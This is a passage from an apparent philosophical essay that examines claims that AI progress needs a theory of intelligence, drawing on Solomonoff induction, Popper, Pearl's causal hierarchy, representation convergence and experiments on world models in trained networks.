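The VC dimension is also a poor predictor of how neural networks perform on new cases. Buchholz and Raidl (2022) explain in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* that large networks can fit a vast range of data. By that measure, they should do badly on new cases, yet they often do well. One likely reason is that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, tends to settle on small weights, which correspond to simpler rules.

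This matters for Thomas's claim because it shows that we can predict little about what a large network will learn from the limits of its hypothesis space alone. Much depends on which hypotheses in that space training favours. A needed correction may be in the space even if training misses it, in which case more data or a better training method might find it.

### A learner that considers every program

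In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that considers every computable hypothesis. It starts by giving each hypothesis h the probability

P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / Z

where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for h, in a suitable programming language, and Z is a scaling constant. A hypothesis that needs ten more bits than another starts with 1/1,024 of its probability. The learner then revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrives.

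One objection to Bayesian updating is that it never adds a hypothesis. Solomonoff's learner avoids this problem by starting with every computable pattern as a hypothesis, including any that a hidden person choosing the balls from the urn might produce.

No machine can carry out the full calculation. Finding the shortest program for some data requires knowing which shorter programs would eventually print it, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Even a crude approximation is hard to compute, because there are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits to try. The learner also does well only in a world with regularities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that defending the assumption of regularity by its past success is circular, as Hume said, but considers it absurd to treat every possible observation as equally likely.

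Solomonoff's hypothesis space is closed in Thomas's sense, since nothing ever enters it, but it leaves out no computable regularity. A closed space is therefore not a defect in itself. A follower of Deutsch could object that a program that predicts the data may still explain nothing. A real machine would also have to find good hypotheses among an astronomical number of bad ones, and checking them one by one would be hopeless however much compute developers bought.

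### Whether training counts as conjecture

*Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) contrasts Popper's view, in which science develops on the same principles as biological evolution, with the usual teaching that machine learning is induction from large amounts of data. Buchholz and Raidl think that the usual teaching misses something. They describe gradient descent as a series of hypotheses, each a different setting of the weights. The average error of hypothesis h on n training examples is

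R(h) = (1/n) × (sum of the errors on the n examples)

In their account, a new hypothesis falsifies the old one when the new one has a lower average error. They admit that training differs from science in some ways. It usually reuses a fixed set of data instead of seeking new tests, and it rejects a hypothesis for being less accurate than a rival, without having to show that the hypothesis is false.

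In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) rejects this reading because Popper wanted bold guesses that risk refutation, whereas gradient descent makes slight changes to a model and never discards it outright. Pietsch considers language models inductive because their builders make assumptions about layers and connections but very few about language. The kind of induction he has in mind compares many varied contexts to find which words make a difference to what follows.

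Pietsch is right that gradient descent is a poor match for conjecture and refutation. The training program uses the current errors to calculate which way to move each weight, so the change is closer to a correction than to a guess. In ordinary training, it also makes the change without checking that the new weights do better on all the data, and a step based on a small batch of examples can increase the total error.

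Evolutionary search fits Popper's description better. A program makes random changes to many candidate solutions, tests them, and keeps the most successful for the next round. The changes are blind: nothing steers them toward success. In *Machine Guessing*, David Miller, who worked with Popper on the proof about probability, accepts that science works this way too, and describes Popper's view of it as blind variation followed by selective retention. Science differs from biological evolution in that people use reason when they decide what to keep.

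If blind variation is acceptable in scientists, it cannot disqualify a machine. Thomas himself says that natural selection creates knowledge, though not explanatory knowledge. He defines a conjecture of the relevant kind as a commitment that observations do not logically imply, that has testable consequences, and that someone makes in response to a problem. A random change to a program meant to solve a problem could meet this definition. A random change to one weight in a network would barely count as a conjecture, since it proposes nothing recognisable about the world. So it matters a great deal what a system varies, and a language model can vary much more than its weights.

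### Hypotheses written in text

Suppose a language model writes a program to simulate an epidemic, and the simulation predicts too few infections. The language model then adds a group of people who spread the disease without symptoms and runs the program again. Its weights have not changed, so it has not moved in the space H(A, V, L). But it has replaced its hypothesis about the epidemic with one that contains a new variable and a new mechanism.

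Thomas uses "hypothesis space" in two senses. His formal definition covers settings of the weights, each of which gives probabilities for the next token. Later in the paper, he says the space consists of candidate mappings, programs or relational structures that a system can "construct, evaluate, and update". The epidemic program is a hypothesis in this broader sense. His claim that training never leaves the space is true under the formal definition, but it does not imply that the model can never write down a theory it needs.

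It is also hard to find a text that such a model could never produce. GPT-2, an older model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, enough for about 10^4,701 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Language models ordinarily give every token a probability above zero, so any theory that fits within the permitted length has some chance of appearing. A tiny chance is useless, but training can raise it, so the low probability is not a permanent barrier.

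Human brains are also closed by the formal definition. Genes and early development settle their general layout, and experience then changes the connections between cells. The possible arrangements of those connections form a fixed space, and a lifetime of learning only moves a person around in it. An ordinary computer also has a fixed set of processor instructions, yet with enough memory it can run any program. Thomas compares general intelligences to universal computers, so he cannot treat this sort of closure as proof that a system lacks generality.

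Thomas has a better reply about memory. By his definition, a system learns only when knowledge becomes a lasting part of its internal state, and a conversation leaves a model's weights unchanged. Developers can let the model save files and read them later. Thomas would call this external memory an engineer's change to the hypothesis space. That is fair, but engineers need to make the change only once, and the model can then store any number of new theories. Thomas also counts notes and tools as part of a chatbot user's memory, so it would be odd to exclude the model's files because they are outside the model.

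Saving a theory to a file still differs from learning it. A physicist who has absorbed a new idea sees old problems differently, whereas a model has to find the right file and interpret it each time. If its weights don't let it understand the idea well, rereading the file may not help. Researchers can measure how severe this limit is, but they cannot deduce it from the model's fixed weights alone.

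### When no person takes part

Thomas's account of borrowed intelligence is plausible for many conversations with chatbots. A mathematician who asks a chatbot for an idea, spots the flaw and suggests a repair has done much of the thinking. The account is weaker for an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of actions by itself. An agent can propose a program, run it, read the error message and try again, saving what it learns in a file. The agent then performs the role that Thomas gave to the person, and nobody guides it between the start and the end.

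AI systems now find proofs that solve open mathematical problems in runs of this kind. A proof checker, a program that tests every step, can do much of the criticism. If nobody supplied the idea for the proof during the run, the person's contribution cannot explain where the idea came from. This refutes Thomas's claim as a general account of where new ideas come from, although he could still deny that a proof is explanatory knowledge in his sense.

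People also usually choose the problem and decide what counts as success, and the training data contains centuries of human conjecture and criticism. This help does not show that the new idea was borrowed, because human scientists also learn from their predecessors and often work on problems that somebody else has set. Choosing problems is a harder test, and Deutsch would consider it essential.

Thomas's point about selective publication applies to agents too. One impressive result means less if a company ran thousands of attempts and reported only the success. A fair trial would set the problem and the standard of success in advance, allow no human intervention during the run, and count the failures. That would show how often the system succeeds and how much compute each success takes. Even a low success rate would be compatible with conjecture and refutation, since most human guesses fail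 too.

This is easier in mathematics, where a checker can settle whether a proof is correct. Theories about disease or the climate have no such checker, so someone or something must design an experiment, decide whether its result is reliable, and work out which part of the theory is to blame if the theory fails the test. Popper's method requires both proposing theories and testing them, so an agent that can write theories but cannot arrange good tests can carry out only half of it.

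### Prediction and the version that survives

In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) argues that an idea is missing, and his argument does not depend on a fixed hypothesis space. He distinguishes generalisation (predicting new cases from the same source as the training data) from extrapolation to different circumstances. Good theories extrapolate very well, as Einstein's did when it predicted the bending of starlight.

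Elton gives examples of machine learning failing on cases unlike its training data. A system that outplayed people at several Atari games failed at one of them, Breakout, when researchers moved the paddle 3% higher. Another system, trained on explosives and propellants, predicted that a sugar molecule would have a high explosive energy. Elton thinks such systems mostly fill gaps between nearby training examples. A scientific theory reaches further because it is hard to vary. Its parts constrain one another, and it has to agree with other established knowledge.

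He proposes two ways to measure this. Internal variability is how much a model can change while still making the same predictions, and a researcher could estimate it from the number of models that fit the data about equally well. External variability is how much a model has to change to fit new circumstances, which he suggests measuring with Kolmogorov complexity. Low values are better for both. Swapping two units in a network along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes, so a useful measure of internal variability would have to ignore such differences, just as it would ignore whether a theory is written in English or French.

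Simplicity cannot replace these measures. Elton quotes Deutsch's remark that "Demeter did it" is a simple explanation but easy to vary. A preference for short programs may help a learner predict, but it does not guarantee a good explanation.

Elton concludes that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, will never be capable of some kinds of extrapolation. His evidence does not support a permanent limit, because most of the failures involve systems trained for a single game or narrow task, and his statement that all AI systems were narrow does not fit the language models that followed. He also treats explanations and predictive models as the same kind of thing, since both turn observations into predictions. On that view, a trained model could in principle be a good explanation.

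He is right on the narrower point that accurate predictions on familiar data do not show that a model has a good explanation, because a model could make them by filling gaps between examples. Developers also cannot assume that lowering prediction error further will produce one. This leaves open whether scale can supply what is missing. If larger models became better at proposing theories, testing them and extending them to unfamiliar cases, developers would not need a theory of creativity first. If they kept improving at prediction but not at those tasks, that would be real evidence that an idea is missing.

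## What observation can and cannot reveal about cause and effect

Thomas's other premise, based on Judea Pearl's mathematics of cause and effect, is that a learner that only observes cannot in general tell what would happen if somebody changed something. If this applied to current AI systems, more data and compute would never give them interventional competence, the ability to predict the results of such changes.

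### Seeing, doing and imagining

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary disease that a quarter of patients naturally resist. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and seldom to others. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

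If the doctors gave the drug to every patient, only the resistant 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to nobody. In the hospital's records, however, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. The treated patients did well because most of them were already resistant.

Let X = 1 mean that a patient takes the drug and Y = 1 that the patient survives. In the records, the chance of survival among patients who took the drug, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), is 0.74. The chance of survival if everyone were given the drug, which Pearl writes as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), is 0.25. He calls the first kind of question seeing and the second doing. A third kind, imagining, is about what would have happened to particular people if things had gone differently. For example, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have survived with the drug. No experiment can check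 this directly, because those patients are dead.

A structural causal model can answer all three kinds of question. It consists of:

- the variables of interest, such as blood pressure, treatment and survival;
- background variables that the model does not explain, such as resistance and chance;
- an equation for each variable of interest, which gives its value from its direct causes and the background variables;
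- the probabilities of the background variables.

Anyone who has the model can easily work out the effect of do(X = 1) by replacing the equation for X with X = 1 and leaving the other equations alone. In the example, this removes the doctors' rule for choosing patients, so resistance no longer affects who takes the drug. But a learner usually has only data that the model produced.

### Three mechanisms, one set of data

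Suppose X and Y are two coins. Each lands heads (1) half the time, and they agree in 80% of rounds. Both are heads in 40% of rounds and both are tails in another 40%, while each kind of mismatch accounts for 10%. At least three mechanisms could produce this record:

- **X causes Y.** X lands at random. Y copies it, except in a random 20% of rounds, when Y takes the opposite value.
- **Y causes X.** Y lands at random, and X copies it with the same rate of error.
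- **A hidden cause drives both.** A third coin, which nobody sees, lands at random. X always copies it, and Y copies it with a 20% rate of error.

Someone who sees X land heads should expect Y to land heads with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, whichever mechanism is at work. The mechanisms' predictions differ only when someone sets a coin by hand.

| Mechanism | Chance of Y = 1 after seeing X = 1 | Chance of Y = 1 after setting X to 1 | Chance of X = 1 after setting Y to 1 |
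|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hidden cause | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If X causes Y, then Y still copies X after someone sets X to heads, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If Y causes X, or a hidden coin influences both, setting X only breaks X's connection to whatever normally determines it, and Y still lands heads half the time. Setting X therefore cannot distinguish these last two mechanisms, but setting Y can. After someone sets Y to heads, X lands heads 80% of the time if Y causes X, and 50% of the time if a hidden coin influences both.

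Watching more rounds does not help tell the mechanisms apart. Suppose a Bayesian learner starts by giving each of the three a probability of one third. Any given record of the coins is equally likely under all three, so after a million rounds the learner still gives each one third. If someone then sets X to heads ten times and Y lands heads in eight of them, the learner's probability that X causes Y rises to 77%. Thomas argues that Bayes' rule cannot itself supply the idea of an intervention, but once the learner's hypotheses include the causal mechanisms, updating on experimental results works in the ordinary way.

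The observations narrow P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) to between 0.4 and 0.9. X lands heads by itself in half of all rounds, and setting it to heads would change nothing in those rounds. Y is heads in four fifths of them, which contributes 0.4 to the probability. In the other half, if X were set to heads, Y might land heads in anywhere from none to all of the rounds, which adds between 0 and 0.5. An observer can therefore rule out some claims about the effect of setting X, but cannot tell whether it has any effect.

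### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the coin example is typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem covers models with finitely many possible values and no causal loops. For almost every such model, another model produces the same observations but gives a different answer to some question about interventions. Likewise, another model produces the same experimental results but gives a different answer to some question about what would have happened otherwise. "Almost every" means that the exceptions to either claim have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one.

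Bareinboim and colleagues show that observational data alone never determine the effects of every intervention. If the variables are correlated or otherwise dependent, a model in which one hidden cause drives them all, and none affects another, can reproduce the data. If the variables look unrelated, the data may still conceal an effect. In one example, half of the patients take a drug, and the recovery rate is 50% whether or not they take it, so the drug appears useless. But if a quarter of all patients would recover only with the drug, and none of them take it, giving it to everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

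Experiments have limits too. Suppose half the treated patients in a trial recover, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may do nothing to anyone, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. The trial's averages would be the same in both cases, so they cannot show whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

This is true however clever the learner is and however much computing time it has, and it applies equally to a person who could only watch the coins. The theorem still allows that some causal questions may be answerable, because it concerns the whole set of questions at a level, not each question separately.

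### Larger networks have the same problem

A neural network with enough units can approximate any function, but this does not mean that a large one can learn any causal model from data. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) studied structural causal models in which a neural network calculates each variable from its causes and random noise. They proved that for every structural causal model with finitely many values, there is a model of this kind that matches it exactly at all three levels. They also proved that training such a model to reproduce the observations almost never guarantees correct predictions about interventions.

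The two results are consistent because a network that can represent a causal model may still be unable to identify it from observations. A network can represent all three coin mechanisms, but training on observed rounds does not favor the correct one. Unlike the corrections to Thomas's unreachable errors, the correct mechanism is already in the hypothesis space, so enlarging the space would not help.

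Xia and colleagues also describe how a causal diagram can help. Researchers supply the diagram, which shows which variables directly affect which others and where hidden causes may act. A training procedure can then determine whether the data and the diagram together are enough to determine the effect of an intervention. If they are, the network can estimate it.

### Models that converge on one picture of the data

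Thomas directs the argument at a proposal by Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who suggest in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different large networks are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of one world, so networks trained on either might come to represent that world in the same way.

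A network converts each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, its representation. The lists from two networks are hard to compare directly, so the researchers compared which items had similar representations in each network. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, and measured the overlap. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another's.

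Huh and colleagues give several reasons why scale might cause this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to include the best one, and networks tend toward simple solutions. They also work out what the shared model would be in an idealised world, where every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence. Certain learners, trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not, would end up measuring the similarity of a and b, up to a constant, as

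K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the chance of a and b occurring close together. As a check on real data, they worked out the similarity of colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and from language models trained on text. The results were roughly the same, and both resembled human perception.

For the coins, the formula gives log(0.4 / 0.25), or about 0.47, for two heads, and log(0.1 / 0.25), or about −0.92, for a head and a tail. These values are the same for all three mechanisms. Swapping a and b also leaves K unchanged, so K cannot show which coin affects the other. Two networks could therefore represent the data in exactly this way without either having the information needed to predict what happens when someone sets X.

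This is Thomas's objection to a strict reading of the hypothesis, in which the shared representation alone would be enough to answer questions about interventions correctly. He also considers a looser reading, in which a later part of the network adds causal assumptions. Training both parts together would then push the representation to keep whatever distinguishes one mechanism from another, and different networks might no longer converge. He suspects that the observed convergence reflects a common way of training networks and would look different if they learned from interventions.

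The objection succeeds against the strict reading, but Huh and colleagues claim only a statistical model. The objection is more serious for their further claim that their arguments roughly fit the view that scale is enough to reach high levels of intelligence, though perhaps not efficiently. If intelligence includes the ability to predict the effects of interventions, convergence on co-occurrence statistics cannot support that view.

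It is also uncertain how far models have converged. The overlap between language and vision models reached only 0.16 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is high. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models that predict the results of actions, which are the most relevant case for interventions.

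### What text adds

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, uses Pearl's hierarchy to argue that nearly all current language models are provably restricted to the first level because they learn only from observational data. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, finds a similar limit by comparing next-word prediction to Granger causality, a statistical concept in which one thing counts as a cause of another if its past helps predict the other's future. By this definition, a falling barometer counts as a cause of storms, even though forcing its needle down does not produce rain.

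These arguments do not account for the experiments that people describe in text. A language model does not choose its training text, so the text is observational data for the model. But people wrote much of that text after changing something and seeing what happened. A sentence such as "we set X to heads a thousand times, and Y landed heads 803 times" contains the information that watching the coins could not supply. Text also states causal facts directly, including that barometers do not cause storms. A model that learned to continue such sentences correctly would have information about interventions without having made one.

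Pearl's claim allows for this. In a passage that Xia and colleagues quote, he restricts it to deep-learning systems that "use only rung-one data" and have no causal model. The theorem does not settle how a model uses its information, so Fokoué can still reply that the model's causal answers come from regularities in its text and not from understanding. The theorem also does not show that the model can do more than repeat known effects. To predict the effect of a new drug with no published trial, for example, the model would have to combine what it has read about the disease, the drug and similar treatments. Finding out whether trained models do this requires experiments.

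Causal knowledge from text may also be too vague to give a number. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) point out that a learner with the right causal assumptions but the wrong observational statistics isn't guaranteed a correct answer either. They tested language models on ten datasets about the American population, with questions such as whether a person of a given age had ever used marijuana, and compared the distribution of answers with the real one. The models did poorly overall. This weakness is in what models remember, so it should matter less when a model can look up the statistics and calculate with them.

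### Assumptions that make an effect identifiable

An effect is identifiable if the available data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review of three ways to formalise cause and effect, emphasises that causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. With suitable assumptions, observation can be enough to identify an effect.

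The imaginary disease is a case of this. Suppose an analyst has only the hospital's records but assumes that, apart from chance, doctors choose whom to treat by blood pressure alone. Among patients with the same blood pressure, treatment then has nothing to do with resistance, so comparing them is fair. The analyst finds the survival rate of treated patients in each blood-pressure group and weights it by the size of the group:

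P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z) × P(z)

where z stands for each blood-pressure group in turn. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of patients, and all of those who take the drug survive. Of the treated patients without it, only 1.64% survive. The sum is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164, or 0.25, which is the correct answer. Nobody had to run a trial. If the doctors also had some private way of sensing resistance, however, the same calculation would give a wrong answer, and the records might contain no sign of the mistake.

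Other assumptions can also help identify causes. An analyst may know of something, such as a lottery for places, that affects the outcome only by changing who gets a treatment. Or the analyst may have data from several hospitals and assume that true causes work the same way in all of them, while accidental correlations vary. The order of events also rules out some explanations. If X happens before Y, then Y cannot cause X, but an unobserved factor may still cause both.

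Theory does enter here, because the assumption about the doctors is a conjecture in Thomas's sense. But it is a theory about how a hospital works. A system could read it in a textbook, receive it from a user or propose it itself, without anyone having a theory of intelligence.

### Systems that can intervene

A system can also learn what causes what by acting. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of doing, because the learner chooses actions and observes their results. An agent that could set X to heads 100 times would expect about 80 heads for Y if X causes Y and about 50 otherwise. Chance would typically move these totals by four or five, so the agent could easily tell the two cases apart, which it could not do from any amount of observation alone.

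Language models now perform interventions when they use tools. For example, an agent can change one line of a program, keep the rest unchanged and run it again. It can then repeat the test and try another change, much as a scientist would in a laboratory.

What the agent learns depends on what it can change. Training a chatbot on people's ratings can teach it which answers earn high ratings, but it isn't an experiment on the diseases or economies those answers describe. Simulations make experiments easy to run, but their results are only as good as the mechanisms programmed into them. Somebody eventually has to give a new medicine to patients and wait to see what happens. The agent also has to choose informative experiments. If X and Y are correlated, an agent that only sets X can't tell whether Y causes X or a hidden cause affects both.

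### What a competent agent must have learned

The theorems discussed so far concern what a system can learn from data. Researchers at Google DeepMind have instead asked what an agent must already have learned if it behaves well under enough different conditions.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes part of its environment and then makes a decision. Someone changes the environment by fixing, shifting or flipping the values of variables, or by choosing among such changes at random. The agent knows what changed but cannot retrain. The paper proves that if the agent makes the best decision after every such change, its decisions determine the causal structure and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its success. If its decisions are only nearly the best, they determine an approximate causal model, which may omit some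 weak causal links.

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. In the coin example, suppose an agent bets on whether Y will land heads. An experimenter tells the agent p, then sets X to heads with probability p and otherwise sets Y to tails. Let q be P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Y then lands heads with probability p × q, so an ideal agent switches its bet from tails to heads when p × q passes 0.5. If it switches at p = 0.625, q must be 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. If it never switches, whatever the value of p, q is at most 0.5. An outsider can therefore calculate the effect of setting X from the agent's bets, even if nobody designed the agent to represent causes.

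The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it cannot observe. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments. It also applies only where the agent's decision does not alter the environment that determines its success, so it covers a doctor making a diagnosis but not one treating a patient. Richens and Everitt expected that this last restriction could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, that covers decisions which do alter the environment.

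Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes in the environment with changes in the goal. Their agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules stay the same and in which it can get from any state to any other. It can pursue goals with up to n sub-goals, and for each goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. From the agent's choices alone, an outsider can then estimate P with an error of at most

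√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.19 if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, and about 0.06 if it can handle 101. The outsider estimates the probabilities by offering the agent enough choices between alternatives. For example, if a maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer, its choice shows which it is more likely to succeed at.

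Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment. Its average error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. They also proved that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain any information about the environment's transition probabilities.

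Handling new goals requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. If X and Y change at the same time, an agent may know exactly how each of its actions affects the pair without knowing whether X affects Y or Y affects X. It could plan perfectly until someone interfered with X or Y. The environments in the 2025 theorem are also much simpler than a hospital or an economy, where much is hidden and the rules change.

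Both theorems show that if a system trained by ordinary methods became reliable enough under enough changes, it would have to have learned a causal model, even if none was built in. They do not show that any training method will produce such a system. Richens and Everitt note that rewarding an agent for adapting gives it an incentive to learn the causal model, but that it cannot do so if the training data and assumptions do not determine the model.

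### Where the limit lies

In the coin example, a learner still cannot tell the three mechanisms apart if it watches for longer, uses a larger network or trains with more compute. The limit comes from the kind of data the learner has and the assumptions it makes, so Thomas is right that more of the same observations cannot remove it.

This limit on observation does not mean that theory limits progress toward general AI, because people face the same limit and get around it by running experiments and guessing at mechanisms. The theorem would support Thomas's wider thesis only if AI systems could do neither. But their training text contains the results of a vast number of experiments, and some systems can run their own. They may be bad at inventing causal assumptions and choosing tests, and fixing that may take a new idea, but no theorem about observation shows this.

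The theorem also does not support the view that scale alone is enough, because the benefit depends on what developers scale up. More compute can allow millions of additional experiments in software or simulation, but it cannot shorten a five-year clinical trial to a week. In subjects where the untested mechanisms matter most and experiments are slow, the main limit on progress may be the supply of experiments rather than compute or ideas about intelligence.

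## Experiments on whether trained models learn causes and mechanisms

Theorems about observation establish what an ideal learner can infer from data. To find out what real networks learn, researchers train small ones in artificial worlds whose causes they know exactly, and ask large language models causal questions.

### Learning to experiment from other people's records

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an agent could learn to experiment, and to use the results, by studying records of others' experiments. The simulated environment had five variables, A to E, with a new random set of causal links in each round. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured the others, then used the results to push one chosen variable as high as possible. The agent learned only by imitating the expert's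 recorded moves.

D never affected E in the training records, even indirectly, but it strongly affected E in the test rounds, where the agent could now set variables itself. The agent detected the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices agreed with the ideal strategy more often than with four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent experimented correctly on sets of five that it had not seen in training.

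The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. The rewarded feature was always one of two in its four worked examples, and it was the third in the test. Chinchilla succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the agent had more than observational data. The expert's records, like text that reports experiments, contained the results of interventions, and the agent also intervened during the test. A follow-up confirmed that the agent needed to intervene in the new world, not just observe it.

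The study therefore counts against the claim that a passively trained system can never gain interventional competence. It shows less about invention. The agent learned to carry out experiments and use the results, but it did not have to think of experimenting or propose variables beyond the handful it was given. It also had a perfect demonstrator and a world without causal loops.

### When observation and experiment disagree

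Real training data mixes observations with experiments, and the two can support opposite conclusions, as in Simpson's paradox. Suppose a hospital has 100 mild and 100 severe cases of a disease, and its doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases.

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
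| All | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

The drug raises recovery by ten percentage points in both groups, yet treated patients overall recover less often than untreated ones. If doctors decide whom to treat based only on severity, giving everyone the drug would bring recovery to 65%, compared with 55% if nobody took it. An analyst without severity data would conclude that the drug is harmful.

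Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial worlds in which a hidden cause made X and Y negatively correlated, although raising X raised Y. Xun trained a small language model with 26 million weights on text records from simulated worlds. For each test question, Xun gave the model four records from a new world and asked what Y would be if someone set X to a given value.

Xun raised the share of interventional examples in training, which should help if experimental data teaches a model about causes, but accuracy on the direction of the effect did not steadily improve. At shares of 0, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 100%, accuracy was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Each score seems to rest on only ten worlds, so a difference of 0.1 may reflect a single world, and Xun attributes the initial 0.5 to luck. The predicted effect grew from 0.169 to 0.384 as the share rose, but it remained in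 the wrong direction.

The flat result is less surprising than it looks, because all four records in these questions were observational, and such records alone cannot settle the direction of an effect. Xun then kept training fully interventional and changed the kind of record that came with each question, with a separate model for each kind. The results for 50 worlds were:

| Records shown with the question | Right direction | Close to zero | Wrong direction |
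|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

With mixed records, the model often followed the correlation even though the records included relevant experiments. Doubling the number of experiments did not help, but when the observations were deleted, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds without retraining. Xun argues that training rewards copying the correlation because few pairs of variables share a hidden cause, so the shortcut gives the right answer for most pairs. The model does learn to use experiments, but observations in the prompt suppress that ability.

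The 41 correct answers probably overstate the model's ability. Every effect in these worlds was positive, so a model could do well by always predicting that X raises Y. The models nearly did that on textbook problems with both positive and negative effects, where about 96% of their predictions for negative effects were positive. Xun then retrained them on worlds with effects in both directions. The experiments-only model now used the experiments to predict the direction, at least in worlds like those it had trained on. The mixed-records model predicted almost no effect, so mixed evidence remained a problem after the correction.

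### A board and a street map inside a network

Researchers have also run experiments to find the mechanism behind a network's predictions. In a 2022 study, a network that learned Othello from lists of moves represented the board internally and, according to Transformer, used that representation to play.

Researchers usually look for such a board with a probe, a simple program trained to read it from the network's activity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues object in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) that a probe may be able to read information that the network doesn't rely on. They instead tested what networks learn easily. They gave each Othello position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and briefly retrained the networks on 100 examples. A network that sorts games by position should give the same label to two move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency,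 a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71.

When Vafa and colleagues retrained networks to output the whole board, they often produced one that was wrong in places but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board, which is all that predicting legal moves requires. Still, the transformer had learned a good deal about the board from training on Othello. When trained to identify which colour had more discs, it was 96% accurate, compared with 75% for a transformer trained from scratch.

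The street-map study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), has also turned out to be less clear-cut than it first seemed. It trained transformers on routes between the real start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. The models gave good driving directions until the researchers introduced detours, but the map of New York implied by those directions was nonsensical.

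Part of the problem may have been too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used deeper networks and six passes through the data, because models had generally not finished improving after the single pass in the original study. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the inside of a Manhattan model and found that it represented the intersections and the streets between them accurately. A map rebuilt from a model's directions can be nonsensical even when its internal map is accurate, because the mechanisms that track its position on that map may fail. This weakens the original study as evidence that prediction teaches no mechanism. The model could still give bad directions around a detour, however, because good directions need both the map and the tracking.

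### Orbits without the law of gravity

In the early 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force between any two bodies:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that could predict orbits had also found this law. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions were nearly perfect, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation.

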